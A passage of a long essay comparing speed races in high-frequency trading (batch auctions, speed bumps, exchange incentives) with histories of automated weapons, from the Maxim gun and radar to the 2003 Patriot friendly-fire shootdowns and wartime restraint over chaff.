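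In American futures, the public data fit a continuing race but cannot confirm it, because they omit the failed messages that would settle the matter. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, found that the Chicago exchange CME often processes consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports that a round trip through the exchange it examined takes about 29 microseconds, so an order that arrives sooner than that after another cannot be a response to it. Such clusters suggest a race because both orders were probably responses to something earlier. About a quarter of events came that close together, though only some were true races.

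### Does fast trading make markets cheaper?

Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that speed protects market makers. A firm that can cancel outdated quotes before others trade on them loses less money, so it can offer investors a narrower spread. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) describes this argument and evidence that fast traders move prices towards their lasting values and correct temporary errors.

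Whether fast trading helps seems to depend on whether the fast firm posts offers or takes other people's. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a machine-learning model on Nasdaq records from 2009 that identify fast traders, then used it to estimate their activity in 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in fast trading that posts offers was associated with 28 per cent lower spreads, while the same increase in fast trading that takes offers was associated with 38 per cent higher spreads. The link between posting offers and lower spreads grew stronger during the Covid-19 pandemic, which counts against the fear that fast market makers always disappear in a crisis.

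These are associations, and fast firms may prefer to post offers in stocks that are already cheap to trade. Ibikunle and colleagues warn against treating the sizes as exact effects. The two activities also tend to rise together, so a market may not be able to have one without the other.

Budish and colleagues do not dispute that electronic trading made markets cheaper, but they say spreads are still wider than they need to be. Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people and the race had not yet reached microseconds. If so, investors benefited from automation but gained little from the race that followed.

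Storms between Chicago and New York temporarily remove the speed gap between trading firms while leaving every firm's trading automated. Rain and snow weaken microwave signals but do not affect underground cables, so firms with microwave links lose their lead over firms that use cable. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that market makers then lost less to faster traders and that trading became cheaper. A lasting end to the speed gap had similar effects. Guo and colleagues cite the study among the evidence that speed does harm, although in their own data from Shenzhen faster information also made prices slightly more accurate.

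Traders do not choose when it rains, so this comparison is more convincing than one between stocks that attract more or less fast trading. Storms slow the fastest firms while trading stays automated, and investors benefit. Removing the speed gap would therefore not require anyone to give up automated trading. But the firms know that each storm will pass and keep paying for their microwave towers, so we cannot infer from this comparison whether they would stop investing in speed if the gap closed permanently.

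## Market rules meant to slow trading, and what they did

Storms slow the fastest traders temporarily, but an exchange can slow them at any time because its computer decides when to execute each order. The bluntest method is a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast.

### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their explanation of the crash that September.

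Markets were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. According to the regulators' report, quoted by TraderPlanet, the company used an algorithm that targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. The algorithm ignored price and time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.

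For the first nine minutes, high-frequency traders bought much of what the algorithm sold. From about 2:41 they sold aggressively for three minutes, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If volume doubles from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a target of 9 per cent of volume rises from 1,800 to 3,600, even if the extra trades are only fast traders selling to one another. From about 2:44 few long-term buyers remained, and for a minute and a half the fast traders were largely passing contracts back and forth.

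FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Long-term sellers had together sold 80,000, while long-term buyers had bought only 50,000. At 2:45:28, with the price at its low for the day, the Chicago exchange CME stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the price rose.

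CME's pause did not cover individual shares, where a second crisis began at about 2:45. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

The pause probably helped, since the price started to rise while the original seller was still selling. But this was one event, and a circuit breaker that trips during a steep fall will often trip near the bottom, so some recovery might have followed without the pause. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

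The pause did not remove the incentive to be fast, because the first order to arrive still wins once trading resumes. CME already had this circuit breaker in 2010, when Spread Networks finished its cable between New York and Chicago.

### How a batch auction works

Budish and colleagues propose batch auctions, which would make small leads in speed almost worthless. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, such as one second. During each interval, traders can send, change and withdraw orders without seeing anyone else's. The exchange hides orders so that a fast trader can't mislead the others by posting a large order and withdrawing it at the last moment. When the interval ends, the exchange finds the price at which supply meets demand and executes all the trades at that price. Most exchanges already open the day with a batch auction (Chicago Booth Review, 2013).

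Suppose that in one second, buyers bid for 200 shares at up to $100.02, 300 at up to $100.01 and 400 at up to $100.00. Sellers offer 100 shares at $99.99 or more, 200 at $100.00, 300 at $100.01 and 300 at $100.02. The exchange adds up what each side would trade at each price:

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| $100.00 | 900 | 300 | 300 |
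| $100.01 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| $100.02 | 200 | 900 | 200 |

The price is $100.01, and 500 shares change hands. A buyer who would have paid $100.02 pays only $100.01. Sellers who asked for exactly $100.01 offered 300 shares, but only 200 of these can trade, so each sells two thirds of its offer, no matter whose order came first. The unsold shares can wait for the next auction.

Suppose a fast firm can react to news within 3 milliseconds and a slow one within 4. Both react in time for the auction if the news breaks in the first 996 milliseconds of the one-second interval, and neither does if it breaks in the last 3. The fast firm has an advantage only if the news breaks in the single millisecond between. In general, a lead of *δ* in an interval of *τ* matters for a fraction *δ*/*τ* of the time. A one-millisecond lead in a one-second auction is therefore worth a thousandth of what it is worth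 in continuous trading.

In the earlier example of five trading firms, speed cost 15 cents an hour, and the only fast firm could make at most 120 cents an hour from price jumps. With one-second auctions, a one-millisecond lead would earn that firm 0.12 cents an hour, so it would not buy speed. Any auction interval longer than 8 milliseconds would deter it.

The auction also makes fast firms compete on price. Suppose that news in the critical millisecond raises a share's value to $100.06 while a slow market maker is still offering 100 shares at $100.01. In continuous trading, the first firm to arrive buys them at $100.01. In the auction, arriving first gives no advantage. If three fast firms have seen the news and two bid $100.03, the third can get the shares by bidding $100.04, and they keep outbidding each other until all three bid $100.06. The market maker then sells at $100.06 and loses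 nothing. This protection fails if only one firm has seen the news in time, but that firm will seldom get the chance to take advantage.

*Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order matching, objects that the interval between auctions has to be long compared with the differences in speed. If one firm is a millisecond slower and the interval is 2 milliseconds, both firms reach the same auction only half the time. If the winner is then picked at random, the slower firm wins 25 per cent of the time, compared with 49.5 per cent when the interval is 100 milliseconds. The calculation leaves out price competition, which would remove most of the gain from winning whenever both firms reach the same auction.

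Batch auctions could stop reaction times from falling, but they would not give decisions back to people, because one second is too short for a person to follow the news and trade on it. They could still encourage firms to run more error checks. Budish and colleagues note that these checks take time, so continuous trading rewards firms that leave them out.

One-second auctions may also do little against a crash like the one in 2010. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) estimates that auctions would substantially soften the effect of a very large sale only if they were held five minutes to an hour apart.

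### Delaying everyone, or only some

An exchange can make a smaller change by holding orders for a moment before it processes them. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, list such speed bumps, including these:

| Exchange | From | Orders delayed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | October 2013 | All | 350 microseconds |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | September 2015 | Orders that take offers | 1–3 milliseconds, random |
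| Thomson Reuters, United States | June 2016 | All but cancellations | 0–3 milliseconds |
| NYSE American, United States | July 2017 | All | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex, Germany | June 2019 | Orders that take offers | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

Delaying every message by the same amount does not change who wins a race on one exchange. Suppose a price jumps, and a buyer's order reaches the exchange after 100 microseconds, while the market maker's cancellation takes 103. The buyer wins. If the exchange adds a delay of 350 microseconds, the messages arrive after 450 and 453, and the buyer still wins. IEX's delay does somewhat more because it exempts pegged orders, whose prices the exchange moves with the market. IEX can update these before a fast trader's order gets through the delay.

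If the exchange delays only the buyers, the cancellation still arrives after 103 microseconds and the market maker avoids selling at the old price. The buyers still have a reason to be faster than each other, in case the market maker misses the news.

A random delay makes the outcome of a close race largely a matter of chance, since a lead of five microseconds matters little when delays vary by two milliseconds. But Khapko and Zoican show that in theory a random delay for everyone can also raise spending on speed, because being fast is especially profitable when a rival's order happens to get a long delay.

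Opponents of delaying only some orders warn of "quote fading", in which a market maker sees trades on other exchanges while an investor's order waits, and withdraws an offer the investor was counting on. Brolley and Cimon (2018) explain this objection in *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery*, but in their model the exchange with the delay still becomes a better place to trade.

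The economist Jun Aoyagi raises a different objection in Benefits Canada's *Are speed bumps in financial markets accomplishing their goals?* If a speed bump protects market makers, they can offer better prices, so a trader who still reaches an outdated offer makes a larger profit. In the five-firm example, a trader who catches a 6-cent jump makes 5 cents when half the spread is 1 cent, and 5.5 cents when it is half a cent. The larger profit could lead firms to spend more on speed.

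### Speed bumps and batch auctions in the laboratory

Firms keep their spending on speed secret, so Khapko and Zoican studied such spending in a laboratory. They had 56 students at the University of Toronto race for a prize of 100 coins, mostly in groups of three. In each round, students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. An order took five seconds on average if a student spent nothing, and between 0.5 and 2 seconds if the student spent everything. The first order to arrive won, unless a computerised market maker had already cancelled the offer, which took five seconds on average.

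| Delay | Share of coins spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Everyone, fixed | 75% |
| Everyone, random | 71% |
| Students only, fixed | 60% |
| Students only, random | 59% |

Delays that applied to everyone had no statistically significant effect. Delaying only the students cut spending by about a fifth, and longer delays cut it further. With these numbers, in 63 per cent of rounds a five-second delay lets the market maker cancel before any student can trade. The race is therefore worth only 37 per cent as much, but in the remaining rounds the students have as much reason as before to beat one another.

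Real delays of this kind could have a larger effect. In London, winners typically led by 5 to 10 microseconds. A one-millisecond delay is at least a hundred times longer, so a market maker should nearly always escape. However, the prize in the laboratory was fixed, so the experiment could not detect the effect Aoyagi describes.

*Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) compared continuous trading with three-second batch auctions. The experiment had 24 markets of six traders each at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Participants chose whether to act as market makers, try to trade against other people's outdated offers (sniping), or stay out, and algorithms carried out their choices. They could also pay to cut the delay of their messages from 0.5 seconds to 0.1 seconds.

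| Market | Bought speed, continuous | Bought speed, batch | Best spread, continuous | Best spread, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 56% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Volatile, few investors | 69% | 32% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Volatile, more investors, dearer speed | 69% | 21% | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The share of participants who sniped also fell, from between 31 and 58 per cent to between 14 and 21 per cent. Budish and colleagues' theory predicted that everyone would buy speed in continuous trading and nobody would in the auctions. Some of the remaining spending on speed in the auctions may have been sensible, because a 0.4-second lead keeps 13 per cent of its value in a three-second auction, not a tenth of a per cent. By the theory's formula, a participant who alone bought speed could have earned a third more than it cost in the calm market, and about five times what it cost in the volatile market with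 few investors, where spending on speed was highest.

A software fault in the experiment gave priority to the earlier of two orders at the same price within an auction. This slightly favoured speed, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the benefit of batching. A more serious limitation is that Aldrich and López Vargas built the market to match Budish and colleagues' model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond to the rules roughly as the model predicts, but weaker evidence that batching would bring the same improvement to a real exchange.

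### What happened on real exchanges

Khapko and Zoican cite a study by Edwin Hu, which found that after the SEC approved IEX as a national exchange in 2016, spreads narrowed and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. But IEX had already been delaying orders for more than two years. Aldrich and López Vargas note that approval gave IEX's quotes legal protection, which affected other exchanges too. The improvement may have come from more orders reaching a delayed market, or from a new competitor. Zhu (2022) quotes the SEC as saying that it approved IEX to "promote competition and innovation".

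Jain (2020), in *Effects of a Speed Bump on Market Quality and Exchange Competition*, reports that traders reacted more slowly to changes in the order book after a speed bump began. Exchanges that planned no speed bump lost market share and earned less on their investments in fast equipment. These results are consistent with a slowing race, but the delay itself may account for some of the longer reaction time.

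TSX Alpha's random delay applied only to orders that took offers. Khapko and Zoican describe two studies of it that disagree. Chen and colleagues (2017) found that trading conditions worsened across the Canadian market. They thought fast market makers were watching other exchanges and cancelling their offers on Alpha before delayed orders arrived, which is the quote fading that opponents had predicted. Anderson and colleagues (2018) found no effect on the market as a whole, and found that traders who often used Alpha completed more of their orders. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so it's hard to attribute either result to the delay alone.

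NYSE American copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in July 2017 and soon gave it up. By July 2020, IEX's was the only delay still operating that applied to everyone, according to *Speed Bumps*, a university course page that cites Aoyagi. This is weak evidence about whether such delays help investors, since an exchange may drop a rule simply because it brings in no business. Eurex, by contrast, first delayed orders for options on French and German shares and had extended the rule to all its share and index options by February 2022.

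The best evidence on batch auctions comes from Taiwan, because its stock exchange used them for the whole market. In 2010 the exchange held auctions every 25 seconds, which gave a person enough time to see a price and respond. It had shortened the interval to five seconds by the time it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar Korean ones before and after the switch. Prices moved further against market makers after each trade, as expected if fast traders were hitting more old offers. Market makers' other costs and profits fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. The increase came from heavily traded shares, while the two effects cancelled out in the least traded ones. Trading volume also rose, and Indriawan and colleagues think latency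 arbitrage was the likely cause.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same switch, that continuous trading lowered spreads and made prices more stable. Citadel Securities is a large high-frequency trading firm, so it has a stake in the answer. Indriawan and colleagues' measurements are also open to dispute, because a batch auction has no continuous bid-ask spread and they had to estimate one from the orders left unfilled after each auction.

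The switch also coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic did not cause it, since the exchange had announced the date in November 2018, and the comparison with Korea should remove much of the pandemic's effect. The comparison cannot remove the effect of other rules that changed the same day. TWSE's *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018) lists new order types and a modified circuit breaker. On balance, the Taiwanese evidence supports the claim that batch auctions protect market makers in busy shares, but it does not show how much firms spent on speed before or after the switch.

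### Why exchanges keep the race going

Exchanges still don't switch to batch auctions, although an exchange that offered them should attract business if they help investors. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) summarises a model by Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim that explains why. American stock exchanges compete so hard that they earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade, but they earn more than $1 billion a year by selling speed, such as faster data and connections.

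In the model, an exchange that switched alone would succeed, because traders can easily send their orders wherever the price is best. But its rivals could copy it just as easily. Nobody would then pay for speed, competition would push trading fees to zero, and every exchange would be worse off. Exchanges that foresee this can cooperate, like players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by all keeping continuous trading, which keeps the traders' race going.

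Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exchange earns 10 a year from selling speed. If it switches to batch auctions, it earns 25 a year until its rivals copy it, and nothing afterwards. If it values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, staying with continuous trading is worth 100. Switching is worth only 25 if rivals copy it after a year, and would be worth more than staying only if they needed at least five years. Budish argues that a regulator could require batch auctions, but that a smaller push might be enough if it made switching profitable for the first exchange.

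Indriawan and colleagues give another reason: exchanges earn more when people trade more, and Taiwan's volume rose after it gave up auctions. Investors are unlikely to campaign for a change either, because latency arbitrage costs each of them very little, while a few firms share large profits from it.

In 2021 the SEC allowed the exchange operator Cboe to hold batch auctions on BYX, one of its smaller American exchanges, but Cboe planned to keep continuous trading there too. Cboe and Deutsche Börse also run batch auctions in Europe, where they grew after the European Union limited trading in dark pools. The growth, which prompted a review by the European markets regulator, may owe more to those limits than to any wish to escape the speed race. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges had not replaced continuous trading with batch auctions. In September 2026 *Evolution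 of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* described the European auctions as running alongside continuous trading. Traders can keep racing in the continuous market, so an optional auction protects only those who use it.

### One clock for every trader

Exchanges could try all these rules because a single operator controlled when every trader's orders took effect. An order does nothing until the exchange's computer processes it, so a trader cannot evade a 350-microsecond delay by building a faster machine. The exchange doesn't have to inspect anyone's software, and the traders don't have to trust each other or agree to the rule. For example, CME could stop a market for five seconds without asking the firms trading in it.

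An exchange operator can set rules only for its own market. Nearly all trading in Taiwanese shares took place on one exchange, so its five-second auctions applied to almost everyone. An American trader who dislikes a delay on one exchange can buy the same share on another. Only a regulator can impose a rule on every exchange, and rival armed forces have no similar operator or regulator with authority over them.

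## Machine guns and radar: two histories of automatic weapons

Armed forces have bought automatic weapons since the 1880s, with no higher authority controlling how quickly they did so. If a faster weapon forces every rival to follow, the machine gun should be an early example, because it greatly increased the firepower of a few soldiers and any major army could buy one. Radar-guided weapons, which began to appear in the 1930s, are closer to a race for speed. Machines took over tracking, then aiming and eventually, in some modes, firing.

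### What the Maxim gun automated

Early machine guns such as the Gatling fired only while a soldier turned a crank. In 1883 the American-born inventor Hiram Maxim built a gun that used the energy of each shot to load the next cartridge. The shot drove the barrel and breech block backwards together for a short distance. The block then unlocked and kept moving, which pulled the empty case out of the barrel and a fresh cartridge from the belt. A spring pushed the block forward again and loaded the new cartridge, and the cycle repeated while the gunner held the trigger. A jacket of water cooled the barrel.

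Such a machine gun could in theory fire over 500 rounds a minute, but rapid fire in combat usually meant about 250, fired in bursts, according to 1914-1918-online's *Machine Gun* (2015). A well-trained British rifleman could fire about 15 aimed shots a minute, so at the combat rate one gun matched about 17 riflemen. Spartacus Educational equates the gun with about 100 rifles, which is right only if each rifleman fires four to six shots a minute.

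A person still aimed the machine gun and decided when to fire. From 1915, British gunners learned to fire over their own troops' heads at ground they could not see. They aimed the guns in advance at places a counterattack was likely to cross, and fired when the infantry sent up flares. Even then, people chose the ground and gave the signal. The machine gun is therefore better evidence of how quickly rivals copy a faster weapon than of whether they give up control of it.

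### Twenty-five years to reach two guns a battalion

The British Army adopted the Maxim machine gun in 1889. In one battle of the Matabele war of 1893–94, fifty colonial police with four Maxims fought off 5,000 warriors. The Matabele had no factories to make such guns and no supplier to buy them from, so Britain's lead did not start a race.

The European powers could have raced, but took their time. U.S. Naval Institute's *Machine Guns* (1942) calls the Maxim an immediate success that most leading powers adopted, which is true of the design but misleading about the quantities. Russia received its first Maxims in 1899 and began making them under licence in 1905, according to *Everything that shoots Is being used*. Historians disagree about Germany. *Weapons of War* credits the Germans with quickly seeing the gun's importance, while 1914-1918-online describes their army as a late convert. By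 1914, in any case, the main armies had similar numbers:

| Army | Date | Machine guns per battalion |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1914 | 2 |
| Britain | February 1915 | 4 |
| France | 1914 | 2 |
| Germany | 1914 | 2, held together by the regiment |

The British figures come from *British Infantry Battalion, 1914–1918*, and the French and German ones from the website Weapons and Warfare. The Western Front Association's *The Evolution Of The Machine-Gun* gives Germany six guns per battalion, but that is probably the figure for a German regiment, which had three battalions and kept its six guns in one company. Grouping the guns made them more effective, which helped create a myth that Germany had far more of them.

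Armies were slow to adopt the machine gun partly because the early guns fired black powder, whose smoke gave away their position. Small-calibre smokeless cartridges, available from the late 1880s, made the gun deadlier and easier to hide. Weight better explains why armies still had only two guns per battalion a quarter of a century later. Maxim's first design weighed 62 kilograms, and armies that planned to win by attacking had limited use for a weapon that could not keep up with the infantry.

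A more familiar explanation is that officers were prejudiced against the gun. Some officers certainly trusted the bayonet and the cavalry charge and dismissed colonial victories as irrelevant to Europe, but their prejudice is hard to separate from the reasonable objection that the gun was heavy and difficult to move across a field.

The timing also suggests that armies were waiting for evidence. For twenty years they had done little about the advantage a rival might gain from machine guns. Then, in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides used the guns successfully against a modern enemy, and within a few years other European armies were buying them faster.

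### More guns, and replies that needed no faster gun

Once the war began, armies expanded their use of machine guns in months instead of decades. Britain doubled its allotment of the guns within the first seven months. On 26 September 1915, German gunners at Loos opened fire on two advancing British divisions from 1,400 metres. The divisions suffered about 8,000 casualties, half their strength. Britain formed a separate Machine Gun Corps that October. On the Marne, the Germans had 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front in 1914 and 31.5 in 1918.

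Britain and France led in light machine guns that a soldier could carry into an attack, and were issuing them to platoons by 1916. Germany followed in early 1917 with a heavier weapon based on its existing machine gun. By then no army was holding back, and production was the main limit. Russia started the war with about 5,000 Maxims but could not build enough to replace its losses.

The armies were racing to have more machine guns, which fired at much the same rate in 1918 as in 1914. The most important responses to the machine gun also had little to do with speed. Soldiers dug trenches, and later attacked in small, independent groups instead of in lines. Artillery, which caused most of the deaths in the war, could destroy a machine gun from beyond its range. From September 1916, armoured tanks could drive towards one. In the duel described earlier, the faster shooter gains most when any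 hit prevents the other from firing back. Trenches and armour made it less likely that enemy fire would do this, so an army could survive without firing first.

### Radar as a way to buy time

The first important use of radar gave people longer to decide. In February 1935 the British scientist Robert Watson-Watt proposed a line of radio stations to detect approaching aircraft. The first trial detected a bomber at barely eight miles. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) points out that a man up the mast with field glasses could have done as well. The system that followed, Chain Home, could soon reliably detect aircraft up to 100 miles away.

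A bomber flying at 240 miles an hour takes 25 minutes to cover 100 miles. A lookout on the coast who could see ten miles would have given two and a half minutes' warning. Fighter Command, the branch of the Royal Air Force that defended Britain, built an organisation to use the extra time radar gave. Radar stations telephoned their reports to a central room, where staff worked out which reports referred to the same aircraft. Other staff plotted the results on map tables. Controllers watching the tables decided which squadrons to send up, then guided the pilots by radio.

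Chain Home sped up the first step of the decision cycle and left the decision to people. Without it, Fighter Command would have had to keep many more fighters in the air or send pilots up too late. Automation therefore reduces the time for human judgement only if the defender uses a faster machine to shorten the whole cycle, or if the attacker becomes faster too.

Britain had no lasting lead in the technology itself. German engineers had built a radar called Freya that could detect targets more than 50 miles away. Watson-Watt's original paper had also described how an enemy might counter such equipment.

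### Guns that aimed themselves

In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1s at London. These were small pilotless aircraft, or flying bombs, that flew at around 400 miles an hour. If a shell took five seconds to reach one, the V-1 would travel nearly 900 metres in that time, so a gunner had to aim at a point well ahead of it. Three devices took over most of the work:

1. The American SCR-584 radar followed the target automatically. It was accurate to about 0.06 degrees, or roughly five metres at a distance of five kilometres.
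2. A predictor, the M9, calculated where the target would be when the shell arrived and turned the guns to that point.
3. A proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in the shell, made the shell explode when it came close enough, so the crew did not have to estimate the moment in advance.

The crews only had to load the guns, according to Wikipedia's *M9 gun director*, though officers still decided when the guns could fire. In their first week on the south-east coast, the guns destroyed 17 per cent of the V-1s that entered their zone, according to *SCR 584*. The rate rose to 60 per cent by 23 August and 74 per cent in the final week of August, with 82 per cent on the best day. The number of shells needed to destroy one V-1 fell from 2,500 to 100.

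Automation does not explain all of the improvement, because the crews also gained practice and the guns had moved to a better position. The fuze's effect is clearer in American naval records. Against Japanese suicide aircraft between October 1944 and January 1945, five-inch guns needed 1,162 ordinary shells for each aircraft they shot down and 310 with proximity fuzes, about a quarter as many, according to NavWeaps. Each figure is based on only about 20 aircraft.

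The V-1 was an unusually easy target for a predictor because it flew straight at a steady speed. Allied fighters also stayed out of the coastal gun zone, so gunners could fire without first checking whether an aircraft was friendly. That check was the hardest decision, and removing it meant nobody had to automate it. The guns could also hit piloted aircraft. At Anzio in Italy in February 1944, four guns with the same radar and predictor shot down five of twelve German bombers in one evening, and German night bombing there dropped sharply.

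Germany had little chance to build a V-1 that could dodge, because within weeks of the gunners' best results, Allied armies had overrun most of the launching sites in France.

### SAGE and the automatic ship

The United States applied the same principles to a continent. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force commissioned a network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, whose first centre opened in 1958. Its computers combined reports from many radars, tracked each aircraft and calculated courses for interceptors, which they could steer by radio. The computers did much of the calculation, but operators examined the tracks on screens and officers decided whether to attack. By the time the network was complete, long-range missiles, which SAGE could not stop, had become a greater threat than the bombers it was built to counter.

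Ships had less time to react. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a shipboard defence of the kind Scharre described. It combines a radar with a modern Gatling gun and, in automatic mode, identifies incoming threats without human input. Aegis, which first went to sea on a cruiser in 1983, connects a ship's main radar, computers and missiles, and lets the crew choose how much to automate. In both systems, a person controls the mode but not necessarily every shot.

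Two disasters in the Persian Gulf illustrate the risks of failing to fire and of firing by mistake. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The captain himself gave the order to fire after his crew told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's data had correctly recorded it as climbing. Having a person in the loop did not prevent the mistake, because the captain had only minutes to act and was misinformed.

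### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system of ground-based missiles that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. An operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls an engineer telling him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles.

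Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where almost anything it detected would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army originally advised crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to control each step. The Army considered this a success and began to rely on the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the dangers, but his conversations with Patriot's developers had no effect.

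The first shootdown came on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what went wrong:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were therefore too broad for the threat from Iraq.
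- The Tornado's electronic identification system had failed, probably because of a power fault, and its crew did not know.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.

The Patriot crew followed their rules and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Either way, waiting would probably have prevented the accident, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's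 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to keep track of other aircraft.

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the computers in automatic mode, which was supposed to give people a chance to check a target before firing. In early April, radio interference made a radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare to fire. A subordinate battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The interceptor searched for the missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

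The second accident happened because the precaution had put a person at the wrong point in the process. An order to make the launcher ready had become an order to fire, but the officer who gave it didn't know this or had forgotten.

Patriot had also done what the Army wanted. American units fired at nine ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. But two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, so the two shootdowns amounted to about one for every 20,000 flights. They made up a large share of engagements because there were so few enemy missiles. More missiles would have lowered that share without making friendly aircraft any safer.

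After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved each launch. This was a halt in the strongest sense, because people took back a decision that a machine had been making. Hawley (2017) says that similar restrictions were still in force fourteen years later.

The circumstances made this change unusually easy. Hawley notes that an approaching ballistic missile often leaves too little time for such approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Some of Iraq's missiles reached their targets in three to four minutes, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). But Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so the coalition lost nothing by the change. In the delegation game, this means the penalty for being slow had fallen almost to zero. If Iraq had been firing a hundred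 missiles a day, the Air Force might have accepted more accidents.

The Army also taught crews that the computer could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it tested a new coordination centre that would give more people a view of the battle. But in a 2006 test of new software, crews made mistakes like those of 2003, and Hawley found in 2017 that training remained too short. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. He still supports near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators.

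### How Britain and Germany held back chaff

The restrictions on Patriot applied to one side's own crews. The Second World War offers a more revealing case for a race between enemies. Britain and Germany each had a cheap way to blind the other's radar, and for a time neither used it.

The method is now called chaff, though the British called it Window and the Germans Düppel. Metal strips reflect radar strongly when they are about half a wavelength long. The main German gun-aiming radar had a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres worked well. A bundle of 240 strips gave an echo like that of a Blenheim light bomber, according to Weapons and Warfare. Ten bundles dropped over a mile made a real bomber almost impossible to pick out.

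*The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the British official history (Webster and Frankland, 1961), records that the chiefs of staff approved Window in April 1942. They withdrew their permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would also affect the radar that night fighters carried. If German bombers copied the trick, British night fighters might be unable to find them.

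People in the air force were already gossiping about Window, and a newspaper had printed a cartoon inspired by it. Officials spread a rumour that the trials had failed. By October 1942, British intelligence was certain that the Germans understood the principle, which removed most of the case for secrecy. The scientist Henry Tizard wanted to use Window at once. But the head of Fighter Command still feared for his night fighters. Bomber Command, which had the most to gain, did not press for its use at a meeting that November, and the chiefs delayed it again.

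The Germans already knew about chaff, so each side was protecting a secret that the other had. *Düppel considerations*, based on the papers of the radar historian Fritz Trenkle, dates German knowledge to 1941. In the usual account, Hermann Göring, who headed the air force, feared that a leak would give the British the idea. By late 1942 the German air ministry was calling for urgent work on countermeasures, and in January 1943 a test station reported on how chaff affected radar.

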